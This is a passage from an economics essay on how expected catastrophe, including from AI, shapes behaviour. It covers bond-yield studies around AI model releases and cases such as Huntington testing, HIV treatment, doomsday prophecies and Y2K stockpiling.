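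But a low interest rate is weak evidence that no one is afraid. The market rate reflects something like an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If people who own 5% of the wealth believed the hazard rate was 6.9% and the rest believed it was zero, the average would be about 0.35%, too small to notice among the other things that move yields. Believers also have little reason to bet on their view. Someone who expects extinction can profit by selling long-term bonds only if other investors become frightened early enough to leave time to spend the money.

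Slemrod expected fear of nuclear war to discourage investment as well as saving, since bombs destroy factories. Companies that plan to build less also borrow less, which pulls interest rates down. Whether rates rise or fall overall therefore depends on how investors expect the catastrophe to affect buildings and debts, as well as people.

### What happened around thirty model releases

The level of interest rates depends on government deficits, central banks, ageing and much else, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies changes in rates around days when investors learned something about AI. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It adds up the daily movements in US government bond yields from several weeks before each release to several weeks after,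 allowing for windows that overlapped.

Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted for about six weeks after the release. Most of it came in the ten to fifteen trading days before the release, which the economists think may be because outsiders often had early access. Yields fell on both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole reason.

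To test whether chance could produce such a result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, the drop in the window of fifteen trading days on either side was statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.039), but the result for thirty days on either side was not (*p* = 0.132).

They then divided the releases by what happened to forecasts on Metaculus. The expected date of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The drop in yields was large and statistically significant only for the first group, where even the thirty-day result passed the test of random dates after correction. Two of the 30 releases, GPT-4 and the first Claude, deserve some suspicion because both came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023,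 when investors were already rushing into government bonds. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, made little difference. Leaving out certain sets of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant, though the direction stayed the same.

Signs of faster AI progress went with lower yields, whereas expecting either prosperity or catastrophe from AI should raise them. In the simplest model, Andrews and Farboodi can explain the fall in two ways. Each release may have lowered expected annual growth in people's spending by about 0.05 percentage points, if *θ* is 2. Or it may have lowered by about 0.1 percentage points the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering.

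If the second explanation is right, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by a total of 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. A chance cannot fall below zero, so they would have had to start in November 2022 with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, or about one in four over ten years, and then become calmer each time a more capable model appeared. That is very hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the sizes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

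The paper also tests whether extreme outcomes can explain all of the movement in bond prices. Suppose an ordinary bond costs $60, an inflation-protected bond costs $80, and both pay out in twenty years. Neither is worth anything to an investor who is dead by then or has no use for money. If a new fear of extinction takes a tenth off the value of both, they cost $54 and $72, and the first still costs three quarters as much as the second. Any change in that ratio must come from beliefs about worlds in which money still matters. Around the releases, the ratio did change for bonds of nine years and longer, though at first the change met only a loose standard of statistical significance. Extreme outcomes therefore cannot explain all of the movement, but the test can't rule out that they explain some of it.

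### Other reasons for yields to fall

Investors can be optimistic about growth and still buy more bonds, for several possible reasons. Maresca's model, in which AI brings the risk-free rate close to zero, offers one. As Andrews and Farboodi describe the model, AI moves wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may expect to survive the transformation but end up poorer, even as the country grows richer, so they save as a precaution.

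In Maresca's earlier model, by contrast, the race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives raises interest rates substantially. A rise in yields would therefore not have been clear evidence of fear either.

A second explanation, from Caballero (2026) in Andrews and Farboodi's description, is that an AI boom enriches people who already save much of their income. They then save even more and put some of that money into government bonds. A third possibility is that growth from AI will help the US government pay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi could partly check this by looking at the price of insurance against a US default. That price mostly did not move with the releases, which counts against the third explanation.

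Other forces should have pushed yields up. Companies that expect AI to raise their profits want to build data centres now, and they compete with the government for loans. Uncertainty lowers yields by encouraging precautionary saving. Because yields reflect all these influences together, investors could have become more afraid of extinction after every release while yields fell, provided that something else lowered yields by more than that fear raised them.

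Share prices do little to settle the question. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500, or even in the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies use and might have been expected to gain from good news about AI. Chow and colleagues had warned that share prices would be hard to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make every share worthless.

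### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) complicates the result further. Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's original sample were closed, meaning that the companies did not release the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Björkegren added many of these, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, bringing the sample to 24 closed models and 23 open ones.

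The yield on thirty-year US bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points over the fifteen trading days before and after a closed release, and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around an open one. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically clearer than the rise around open releases, which was hard to distinguish from the general trend in some checks. Andrews and Farboodi got results similar to their earlier ones when they added only releases from Meta and DeepSeek.

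Model quality does not seem to explain the split. Björkegren found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, or between Chinese open models and others. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive also moved in much the same way around both kinds of release. In this larger sample, whether the forecast date moved closer or further away made no meaningful difference to yields, which fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that the fall came mainly with good news.

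The split could reflect fear of open models, which some people consider more dangerous because users can strip out their safeguards and nobody can recall them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called releasing them "sheer catastrophe". If investors agreed, a rise of 0.11 to 0.15 points would fit a small increase in the hazard rate after each open release. It would fit equally well with a belief that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely and so lead to faster growth. Björkegren also suggests that the rise could come from more borrowing. Any company can build on an open model, and many would have to borrow to do it, whereas the large technology companies can pay for their own AI out of profits. The extra borrowing would raise yields whether or not investors were worried about extinction.

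## Saving, schooling and health when a person's own life is expected to be short

Many things affect bond yields and national saving rates, so neither shows the effect of a shorter time horizon by itself. Medicine provides better tests, because a diagnosis or a new drug can change how long a person expects to live while wages, taxes and interest rates stay the same. These cases all concern an individual's own death, though, and some of the findings apply much better than others to a catastrophe that everyone expects to share.

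### Learning the result of a Huntington test

Huntington disease usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, with involuntary movements, declining mental abilities and psychiatric symptoms. It kills about 20 years later, and no treatment slows it. A short stretch of DNA repeated too many times in a single gene causes the disease, and people with more than 40 repeats will develop it unless they die of something else first. A genetic test has been available since 1993, but most people at risk choose not to take it.

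Every child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, so people who were otherwise alike can learn from the test that their life expectancies are very different. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, estimate that a 25-year-old carrier without symptoms can expect to stay healthy until about 45 and live to about 60. Someone without the mutation can expect to reach 79.

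The researchers used data from a study of Huntington families at 44 research sites. To measure the effect on education, they compared 114 people who tested positive before age 30 and had no symptoms before 35 with 36 people who tested negative before 30. For smoking, they compared 167 carriers with 148 non-carriers, all without symptoms and tested at any age.

| | Carry the mutation | Do not carry it |
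|---|---|---|
| Average schooling | 14.1 years | 15.1 years |
| Completed a bachelor's degree | 36% | 66% |
| Smoke now | 12% | 8% |
| Still smoke, among those who ever smoked | 62.5% | 34.5% |

The gap in degrees is very large, and two checks suggest that the test results caused it. Carriers and non-carriers were about equally likely to have finished high school, which they did before taking the test. Among people tested between 35 and 45, too late for most to change their minds about college, the two groups had similar levels of education. Still, 36 people is a small group, and someone who joins a Huntington study after testing negative may be unusual.

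Carriers also finished college about as often as people who had never taken the test. Oster and colleagues think this is because people who seek testing tend to be better educated, and learning that they were carriers cancelled out that advantage. In the older group, people with either result had more education than the untested, which fits this explanation. But some of the gap between carriers and non-carriers may come from non-carriers' relief. A young woman who has spent years expecting to fall ill may go back to college when she learns that she won't, and the comparison cannot separate her response from that of a carrier who drops out.

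The second comparison uses symptoms instead of tests. Most people with the mutation learn of it when they fall ill, and some fall ill much earlier than others. Compared with people who had no symptoms by 30, the 74 whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to start college and 33 points less likely to finish. The 123 whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 started college at the normal rate but were 14 points less likely to finish. Education therefore fell behind at roughly the age when people learned they had the mutation.

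Illness could have caused this directly, by making it harder to study. But scores on tests of mental ability fell very little in the first few years of symptoms, and people with the disease reported depression no more often than the healthy comparison group. A bigger problem is that the people who fell ill between 25 and 30 had been 7 percentage points less likely to finish high school, long before they had symptoms. Oster and colleagues compared college outcomes only among high school graduates, which reduces the problem but does not explain the gap in high school completion.

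Lost earnings alone may not explain such a large response. Oster and colleagues calculate that, at age 25, a bachelor's degree adds about $330,000 to the present value of a healthy person's future earnings. For a carrier whose symptoms come later, it adds about $267,000. That is only a fifth less, whereas the share who graduated was almost half as large. The cost of studying would make the difference matter more to a student who was already undecided. Some carriers may also have wanted to spend their healthy years on something other than coursework. But about 10% of the people with the earliest symptoms finished a degree that could hardly have earned back its cost, perhaps because they liked college.

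Training at work is closer to a pure investment, since few people do it for pleasure. In a sample of 235, people whose symptoms began between ages 20 and 30 were 27 percentage points less likely to have trained for promotion or advancement than people who had no symptoms by age 40. They were no less likely to have done other training, such as courses their employer required.

Looking after one's health is also an investment. Oster and colleagues estimate that quitting smoking at 40 lowers the risk of an early death by 7.5 percentage points for someone who would otherwise live to 70, but by less than one point for someone who would otherwise die at 50. Carriers who had ever smoked were much less likely to have quit than non-carriers. The non-carriers were seven years older on average and so had had longer to quit, but the gap remained after adjusting for age. People who developed symptoms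 before the usual age for a first mammogram or colonoscopy were 15 percentage points less likely ever to have had one. For many of them this was sensible, because regular mammograms would add about eleven days to the life of a woman with symptoms at 35, compared with about a year for a woman without the mutation.

The size of life expectancy's effect on education is less certain than its direction. Economists measure it with an elasticity, here the percentage change in education that goes with a 1% change in life expectancy. The 2012 paper gave 0.40 for completing college, so a 10% shorter life expectancy would mean about 4% fewer graduates. Oster and colleagues' 2013 article gave around 1.0 for attending college. The difference in outcomes is probably not the only reason for the gap, because in the 2012 results early symptoms reduced attendance by less than completion. The estimate also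 depends on the method, since the 0.40 came from comparing people by symptoms, and comparing them by genetic test gave 0.89 for the same outcome. At 0.40, differences in life expectancy would explain only about a tenth of the differences between countries in college enrolment.

The results on schooling and training should apply to a shared end better than the results on saving do. A degree stops benefiting its holder when she dies, whether or not anyone survives her, while her savings can go to her children. The comparison is still imperfect, because carriers expect years of disability as well as an early death. AI could also make a degree worth less even if it harms nobody, so a student who leaves college because of AI may expect the course to lose its usefulness within their lifetime.

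### When treatment made life longer in Malawi

The reverse case is a population whose life expectancy suddenly rose. In 2004 Malawi began to offer free antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from progressing to AIDS. Clinics in three rural districts began providing them shortly before a 2008 household survey. Patients had to collect the drugs in person, often on foot or by bicycle, so a family 3 km from the clinic gained more than a family 15 km away. Baranov and Kohler followed 1,379 people from 2006 to 2010 and compared how savings changed among families near a clinic and families farther away.

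On average, these villagers put their own chance of dying within five years at 39%, when the true figure for people in their late thirties was about 10%. Taken literally, 39% implies a hazard rate of almost 10% a year, higher than the AI researcher's 6.9%. Their overestimate is somewhat understandable, since the typical respondent went to three funerals a month.

Before the drugs arrived, people near the clinics saved no more than anyone else. By 2010, living about 6 km closer to a clinic raised the chance of having any savings by 10 percentage points and raised the amount saved by about half, or roughly $30. Average cash earnings had been $81 a year. Parents living that much closer also spent about $2.50 more on each child's education every three months, and their children completed an extra third of a year of school. Neither earnings nor spending on children's clothes changed, so the families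 had probably not just become richer. They seem to have saved more partly by spending less on other things.

People who did not have HIV also saved more, even though the drugs could not have improved their health, and their savings rose by more than the average for the whole sample. They had less to fear from a future infection, and their estimates of their own risk of dying fell. Baranov and Kohler calculate that living 6 km closer added about six years to how long people expected to live. The evidence on education is weaker for this group. The effect on education spending was about 30% smaller than in the full sample and too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the gain in completed schooling came from a sample that left out the children of HIV-positive parents.

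Savings had already increased by 2008, on average only seven months after the clinics began treatment, but the overall measure of perceived risk did not clearly fall until 2010. This casts doubt on whether lower perceived risk caused the increase. Baranov and Kohler reply that by 2008 people near a clinic were already more hopeful about how long someone with HIV could live. They also accept that relief itself may have contributed. In related work with Bennett, they found that people near the clinics had better mental health and spent more time on their farms. People who are less afraid may save more because they have more energy, even if they aren't thinking about old age.

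The uninfected villagers are a closer parallel to someone worried about AI than the Huntington carriers are. They were healthy, and the danger they faced might never reach them, but it also threatened their children. The main difference is that a village goes on after a death from AIDS, even with three funerals a month.

### Young adults who expect to die too soon

People can underestimate how long they will live even when they are healthy and few around them are dying. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2015) reports that 28-year-old American men have a 99.4% chance of living another five years but put it at 92.8%. Their estimate implies a yearly risk of death of about 1.5%, when the actual risk is about 0.12%. So a young man with no view about AI may already report a higher yearly risk than the roughly 1% implied by believing that humanity has a 10% chance of ending within a decade.

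Heimer and colleagues surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans online. Young respondents gave a lot of weight to vivid, rare causes of death such as plane crashes, and people who were more pessimistic about their own survival also guessed that more Americans die in crashes. The researchers showed half the respondents the official survival figures for people of their age and sex, but this made little difference to their answers.

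In the standard model of lifetime saving used in the 2019 article by Heimer and colleagues, young people who act on mistaken beliefs about how long they will live save 26% less than they would with accurate beliefs. An earlier draft estimated that they would have 10% less saved at retirement. Both figures are model predictions, and nobody observed the same young people saving more after correcting their beliefs.

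The pessimism may be smaller than the five-year answers suggest. Because the scale stops at 100%, a careless answer to a question whose true answer is 99.4% will nearly always be too low. When the survey asked for an age instead, 28-year-old women expected to live to 84 on average, against an official projection of 86. A true risk of death of 1.5% a year throughout life would shorten their lives by far more than two years.

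The survey offers some direct evidence that beliefs and saving are related. The estimated share of people who spent more than they earned was about 13% among very pessimistic respondents and 5% among very optimistic ones. The link between optimism and saving remained after adjusting for age, income, education and tolerance for risk, but the anxious-person problem applies here too.

### Americans with AIDS who outlived their plans

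Before 1996, an American with AIDS could reasonably expect to die within a few years. Many had life insurance from when they were healthy, and a new industry began buying their policies. In a viatical settlement, an investor pays a dying person a lump sum, takes over the premiums and collects the full payout when the person dies. According to Jacobin's *When the Market Came for the Dying* (2025), sellers got 30% to 80% of the policy's value, depending on how soon they seemed likely to die.

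These sales don't prove that dying people want to spend, because the sellers had other motives. Many needed the money for rent or medicine after losing a job or health insurance. One survivor whom The Independent interviewed had lost his health insurance before he sold two policies, worth $350,000, for about half that. Others had no one to leave the money to. *The Gay Men Who Have Lived for Years With Someone Waiting* (2018) describes a man without children who got $167,000 for a $600,000 policy and later used the money to start a publishing company.

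A fatal diagnosis also makes an existing life insurance policy much more valuable. *Market Evidence of Misperceived Prices and Mistaken Mortality Risks* (Bhattacharya, Goldman and Sood, 2003) gives an example in which investors require a return of 15% a year. A fair price is then 79% of the payout if the holder has about two years to live and 95% if he has six months. Getting sicker increases his wealth on paper, and he may sell part of the policy for that reason alone. In the paper's data, sales by people with HIV best fitted a model in which the sickest overestimated how long they would live and the healthier slightly underestimated it. However, sellers who looked only at the discount and ignored how soon the payout would come would have behaved the same way. A doctor's prognosis is therefore a poor measure of the horizon a patient plans for.

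Then, in 1996, combinations of new drugs began to keep people with AIDS alive. In Orange County, California, deaths from the disease fell from 309 in 1994 to 146 in 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *New Complications for AIDS Patients* describes some of the survivors. Linda, who believed in early 1995 that she had less than two years left, cashed in her life insurance, ate out often, gave money to friends and ran her credit cards to their limits. She went bankrupt a few months before she started taking the new drugs. Greg Sexton, whose doctors gave him a 10% chance of living past March 1996, sold his possessions and put everything into a trust for his two children. He recovered and was living on $844 a month in disability benefits. At the legal aid centre that helped them both, bankruptcy cases among people with AIDS had doubled since 1994.

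In the earlier two-period example, a saver with a one in ten chance of surviving should still keep between 9% and 32% of her money, depending on how much she dislikes lean years. Sexton kept nothing, although he did what he wanted for his children. Linda planned for two years and ran out of money in about that time, so she left herself almost no margin for living slightly longer than she expected, with or without a medical breakthrough.

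Survivors probably lost more from debt and from giving up work than from selling their life insurance. A man who sells his policy and then lives for thirty years has done well from the sale, because he has the cash and pays no more premiums while the investor waits for the payout. If he has run up credit card debt, the card company takes the loss if he dies with nothing, but if he survives he has to pay or go bankrupt. Survivors who had given up work also had trouble returning to it. Sexton found that employers preferred healthy applicants, and lawyers told the newspaper that survivors struggled to explain the gap in their careers.

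These accounts come from people in trouble, some of whom had borrowed to pay for medicine that could cost $1,500 a month. Patients who spent their savings and then died as expected had no reason to see a bankruptcy lawyer, and may have been glad they spent the money. Stories of people who had money and chose not to save it are more useful for judging how expecting to die soon affects saving. A contributor to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, always had a job but threw away whatever the financial planner at work left behind, because there seemed to be no future to save for. *Savings and Moan* (Scott, 2005) describes Tom Swift, who cashed out his retirement funds in 1996 and moved to California to die. When he realised he would live, he went to a financial planner, who told him to keep planning for death. He set up his own advice service for people with HIV, and nine years later he said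 that many of them still didn't save, some because they didn't expect to live long enough.

Their caution about the future may have lasted longer still. In a more recent survey by HealthHIV, an organisation that works on HIV care, half of older people with the virus had no financial plan for retirement. Plenty of older Americans without HIV have no plan either, and the survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this is due to what people with HIV once believed.

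A person who expects AI to kill everyone could repeat Linda's mistakes but could not sell a policy as she did, because no investor would be left to collect. A believer who wants to spend more now has to use savings or borrow, and debt did the most harm to people who expected to die soon but survived. If the catastrophe didn't come, believers would also need help from people who had planned for a future. Sexton's disability benefits came from people who had kept working and paying taxes while he prepared to die.

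## Predictions with a date: doomsday groups and Y2K

Linda and Greg Sexton learned over several months that they were going to live, whereas people who believe a prophecy with a date find out overnight. Researchers can therefore record what these believers give up beforehand and what they do when nothing happens. Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, also had a date, but engineers made that forecast and most people expected to live through whatever happened.

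### Five dollars now or five hundred later

Harold Camping, the elderly president of a Christian network called Family Radio, announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day, everyone else would suffer five months of disasters, and God would destroy all of creation on 21 October. If he was right, nobody, saved or not, would have any use for money after 21 May. His followers therefore expected the world to end for everyone, although the saved expected something much better afterwards.

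*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) tested how strongly people believed Camping's prophecy. On 8 and 15 May, the researchers set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, and asked people to choose between $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks. A patient person who is sure the world will carry on should accept any later sum above $5. Someone who gives the prophecy a 50% chance needs $10, and at 80% they need $25. The researchers could therefore infer the strength of a person's belief from the smallest later sum they would accept, after allowing for ordinary impatience.

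The economists used a lottery to get honest answers. Each person looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. A researcher then drew a ball. Anyone who had circled the drawn amount got a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead. Anyone who hadn't got a $5 cheque they could cash at once. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because the draw set the amount and their answer decided only whether they received it.

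For comparison, the team made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists at a church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe that Christ will return soon, but that nobody can know the date. Half of this group would wait for $7 or less, which is similar to what people choose in laboratory studies. Of the 23 Family Radio members whose answers the economists analysed, 22 turned down every amount up to $500, and the other would have waited for $200. If Camping's followers were otherwise about as impatient as the typical Adventist, most put the chance of the Rapture at 98.6% or more.

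On average, the Adventists put the chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime at about 40%. For someone with forty years left, that is a hazard rate of about 1.3% a year, or 0.1% over four weeks, which should add less than a cent to the $7. Even the AI researcher with a hazard rate of 6.9% should ask for only about four cents more. So the experiment works well for a belief with a date, but it could not detect a sincere belief in an end that might come at any time. A person who makes ordinary choices about next month's money may therefore still expect a catastrophe.

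Augenblick and colleagues also tested whether people would give up the belief if it cost them more money. For some followers, chosen at random, the answer counted only if four coin tosses all came up heads, a 6% chance, while for the rest it depended on a single toss. Someone who thought the world would carry on would lose about $5 on average by refusing all the later sums under the first rule, and about $37 under the second. The followers refused just as firmly under both. But with so few people, the test could have detected only a large difference, and research ethics rules prevented the economists from offering sums big enough to seem coercive.

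The followers' answers may not have measured a probability. In the economists' model, people choose to believe because they think only complete faith will save them. A follower with private doubts might therefore refuse the later cheque because taking it would mean admitting those doubts to God. The economists kept everyone's choices private, so followers were probably not showing off to each other, but privacy would not remove the fear of admitting doubt to God. People who worry about AI have no such reason to avoid hedging, and most of them give odds well below 98.6%.

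### What believers gave up

The experiment showed that Camping's followers meant what they said, but it did not measure what they did with their savings. Several told the economists that they were spending down their money or making similar decisions, and newspapers reported that others were closing businesses. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 on advertisements warning people of the date. Adrienne and Joel Martinez, who had a small daughter and were expecting a baby in June, told National Public Radio that they had left their jobs and budgeted to have no money left on 21 May.

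Fitzpatrick was responding to the higher stakes, and the Martinezes to the shorter future. Nobody counted how many followers did anything similar. Reporters had every reason to look for the most dramatic cases and pass over followers who went to work as usual on Friday 20 May.

Planning to run out of money on the predicted day makes sense only for someone who is completely certain of the prediction. In the earlier two-period example, a saver who puts the chance of the end at 98.6% should still keep about 1% of her money if *θ* is 1, and 19% if *θ* is 3. The $500 offer was too small to distinguish people who were 98.6% sure from people who were entirely sure, but a cautious parent who was 98.6% sure should have kept a good deal of money.

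The best-known American case is the Millerites. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher, calculated that Christ would return in about 1843, and many of his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. Francis Nichol, who went through the newspapers and letters of the time for *The Midnight Cry* (1944), found no good evidence for the white robes they wear in popular stories of them waiting on hilltops. His account calls for some caution because he was a Seventh-day Adventist, and that church grew out of the movement. But the historian Richard Kyle, whom Augenblick and colleagues quote, also describes the Millerites as "quite sober and unmarked by fanaticism", while noting reports that they would make very costly financial decisions as the date approached.

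Some of those decisions are better documented than the robes. Some farmers left their crops in the fields, and after the date passed, the movement's main publisher, Joshua Himes, asked congregations to support members who had nothing to live on. Millerites also made a point of paying their debts before the end. Linda did the opposite with her credit cards, which is the better choice under the theory of saving for someone who will never have to repay. The Millerites expected God to judge them, so for them an unpaid debt was worse than having no money. Their conduct is a poor guide to what people would do if they expected nothing after the end.

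In 1856 a teenage Xhosa girl in southern Africa called Nongqawuse reported a message from the spirits that the dead would rise, bringing healthy cattle and plenty of grain, if the people killed their herds and stopped planting. Cattle were the Xhosa's main form of wealth. The historian Jeff Peires estimates in *The Dead Will Arise* (1989) that believers killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved. When an early predicted date passed in August 1856 without the dead rising, many believers blamed neighbours who had kept their cattle, and the killing continued into the following year.

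Colonial officials said the chiefs had planned the famine to drive hungry men into a war, while many Xhosa later believed that the British governor, George Grey, had planted the prophecy. Peires rejects both stories, though he shows that Grey used the famine to take land and push survivors into working for settlers. He also gives weight to an epidemic of lung disease that was already killing cattle in large numbers, so a man who expected to lose his herd anyway gave up less by slaughtering it.

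The Xhosa believers expected to become rich, not to see the world end, so they resemble people who hope that AI will bring abundance more than Camping's followers do. But Nongqawuse told them they would get the new wealth only if they gave up the old, so killing a cow was more like investing than spending down savings. People who hope for abundance from AI don't think they have to give up their savings to get it. The similarity is in the risk, since a Xhosa family that gave up its herd had nothing to fall back on if the new cattle never came.

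### What happens when the date passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, made famous the claim that a failed prophecy can make believers more eager to spread their beliefs. The psychologists and several paid observers had secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the psychologists, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the evidence, which people can ease by persuading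 others to share the belief.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, challenged this account using Festinger's newly opened papers and UFO magazines of the time, and concluded that Martin's group had recruited all along. In August 1954, Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most active follower, wrote a letter announcing the flood. *When Prophecy Fails* says nobody published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it the next month. The psychologists' own notes describe members working hard to convert five visiting teenagers in the days before the flood was due. On Christmas Day, four days after the flood failed to arrive, a paid observer saw no recruiting.

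The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucermen to pick her up physically. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which neither describe nor defend the prophecy. Kelly concludes that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The evidence for early recruiting is hard to dispute, because much of it was in print at the time. The evidence that members stopped believing is weaker. They scattered partly because the police were taking an interest and Martin feared being sent to a mental hospital, and Kelly accepts that they kept up the new explanation for a few days. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly in effect answers that belief in aliens was common in those circles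 and that the test concerned only the flood.

The charge of deliberate deceit is more disputed. Martin's group treated Riecken as a spiritual figure called "Brother Henry". During the last night of waiting, he made a sarcastic remark about one of Martin's messages, went outside with Laughead and asked for help with his doubts. He came back saying that his faith was restored, and Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Kelly considers this manipulation. Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, accept that the book may distort what happened but think that Riecken, tired and bored at four in the morning, may simply have slipped. They quote notes in which he repeatedly told members that he received no messages. Their doubt is reasonable, since his motives are not clear from the notes. Whatever he intended, The Debrief reports that researchers and paid observers made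 up about a third of the group, so the case cannot show how believers behave when left to themselves.

*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a QOSHE column by the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, defends the wider theory against a magazine article that questioned whether dissonance exists. They point to thousands of later experiments and say the theory never predicted that every disappointed group would become more fervent or stay that way. This may be an adequate defense of the theory, but it leaves little support for the book's lesson about doomsday groups.

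Laughead had lost his job at a university health centre for promoting the prophecy too aggressively. "I've cut every bridge," he told Riecken that night, and so "I can't afford to doubt." If he was right about himself, people who give up a career for a forecast may find it harder to notice that the forecast is wrong. This is one man's account, though, and an undercover psychologist had asked him for it.

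Later studies of other groups mostly found disappointment. Kelly lists a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its date passed, a Baha'i group that shrank and lost conviction, and Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less after failed predictions. *When Rituals Fail* notes that many Millerites left. Those who stayed founded churches that now have millions of members. Such churches are easier to study than groups that dissolved within a month and left few records, so conclusions drawn from them will exaggerate how well belief outlasts failure.

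In the first hours and days, however, Camping's followers tried to save the prophecy. Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 messages from an online forum for believers. Camping had said that the Rapture would begin at sunset in the first time zone to reach 21 May. Two hours after that sunset, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay proposing midnight in Jerusalem instead. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had not accounted for daylight saving time. New dates kept appearing until 23 May, when Camping said that a spiritual judgment had taken place. The messages come only from people who were still posting, and the economists could not trace the followers who had taken part in the experiment.

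The forum's members had to keep inventing new dates because the old one was so precise. People who expect transformative AI within a few years rarely face such a clear test. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that AI brings a 6.9% risk of catastrophe every year and that it brings none. After one safe year, she should lower the probability of the first view only from 50% to 48%. After ten safe years, it should still be 33%. She would be right to update this slowly, but her friends might find it hard to tell her from someone who keeps moving the date.

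### Stocking up for Y2K

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and produce wrong results or stop. Nobody knew how many banks, power stations and hospitals depended on such programs. As with AI today, people with technical knowledge gave the warnings and disagreed about how serious the problem was. But a failed power grid or a closed bank would have been a catastrophe that people could survive.

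Most Americans were not badly frightened by Y2K. In a CBS News poll (1999), 18% expected major problems and 62% expected minor ones. Gallup (1999) asked people what precautions they planned, without suggesting any, and 23% said they would store extra food and 18% water. People were more likely to say they would take a precaution when pollsters named it. In one Gallup survey, 14% mentioned extra cash unprompted, while 25% said they would withdraw a large amount when asked about it directly.

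Answers to the direct questions changed over the final year, according to Gallup:

| Share of Americans who said they would | December 1998 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile food and water | 26% | 42% |
| Withdraw a large amount of cash | 31% | 21% |
| Withdraw all their money from the bank | 16% | 6% |
| Buy a generator or wood stove | 17% | 12% |

By the end of 1999, few people expected serious damage to the economy, yet stockpiling of food had risen. As people became calmer, they dropped precautions such as buying a generator or keeping thousands of dollars at home, but they continued to stockpile food. The likely reason is that a family can eat its spare tins later, whereas a generator is expensive and cash at home may be stolen.

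The Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999) describes a survey of 515 people in the Chicago area, in which 40% planned to store bottled water, 34% food, and 36% to take out extra cash. A substantial number expected no computer failures but wanted to be ready in case their neighbours emptied the shops. This was sensible, but a researcher would have been wrong to infer from their stockpiling that they expected failures. When people fear a catastrophe they could survive, their stockpiling leaves less in the shops, which can give neighbours who don't share the fear a reason to stock up too. An expectation that everyone will die gives neighbours no such reason.

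Fewer people stocked up than had said they would. In a CBS News poll taken after January 1, 2000, about a quarter of Americans said they had stocked up on food or water, and 61% said they had done nothing. The numbers were lower in a later YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over. Only 7% remembered their families stockpiling and 9% remembered them withdrawing cash, though many respondents would have been children in 1999.

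John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, said on 31 December that there were no reports of significant changes in what people were buying, according to Tedium (2016). That could be consistent with the polls. If a quarter of households each bought three extra days of food over the last three months of the year, food sales would have risen by less than 1%, which shopkeepers could easily miss during the Christmas trade. On those figures, the response was real but small, far short of the panic that people sometimes remember.

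### Fifty billion dollars in spare banknotes

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prepared for a much bigger reaction. It ordered an extra $50 billion in banknotes, according to ATM Marketplace's *Fed offers banks Y2K loans* (2002). In the last three months of 1999 it sent banks and credit unions about $80 billion in cash, compared with $23 billion a year earlier (Deseret News, 2000). Most of the Y2K money never left the vaults, and in January the banks began returning about $70 billion. That is more than the increase over the previous year, so the public cannot have kept much of the extra cash for long.

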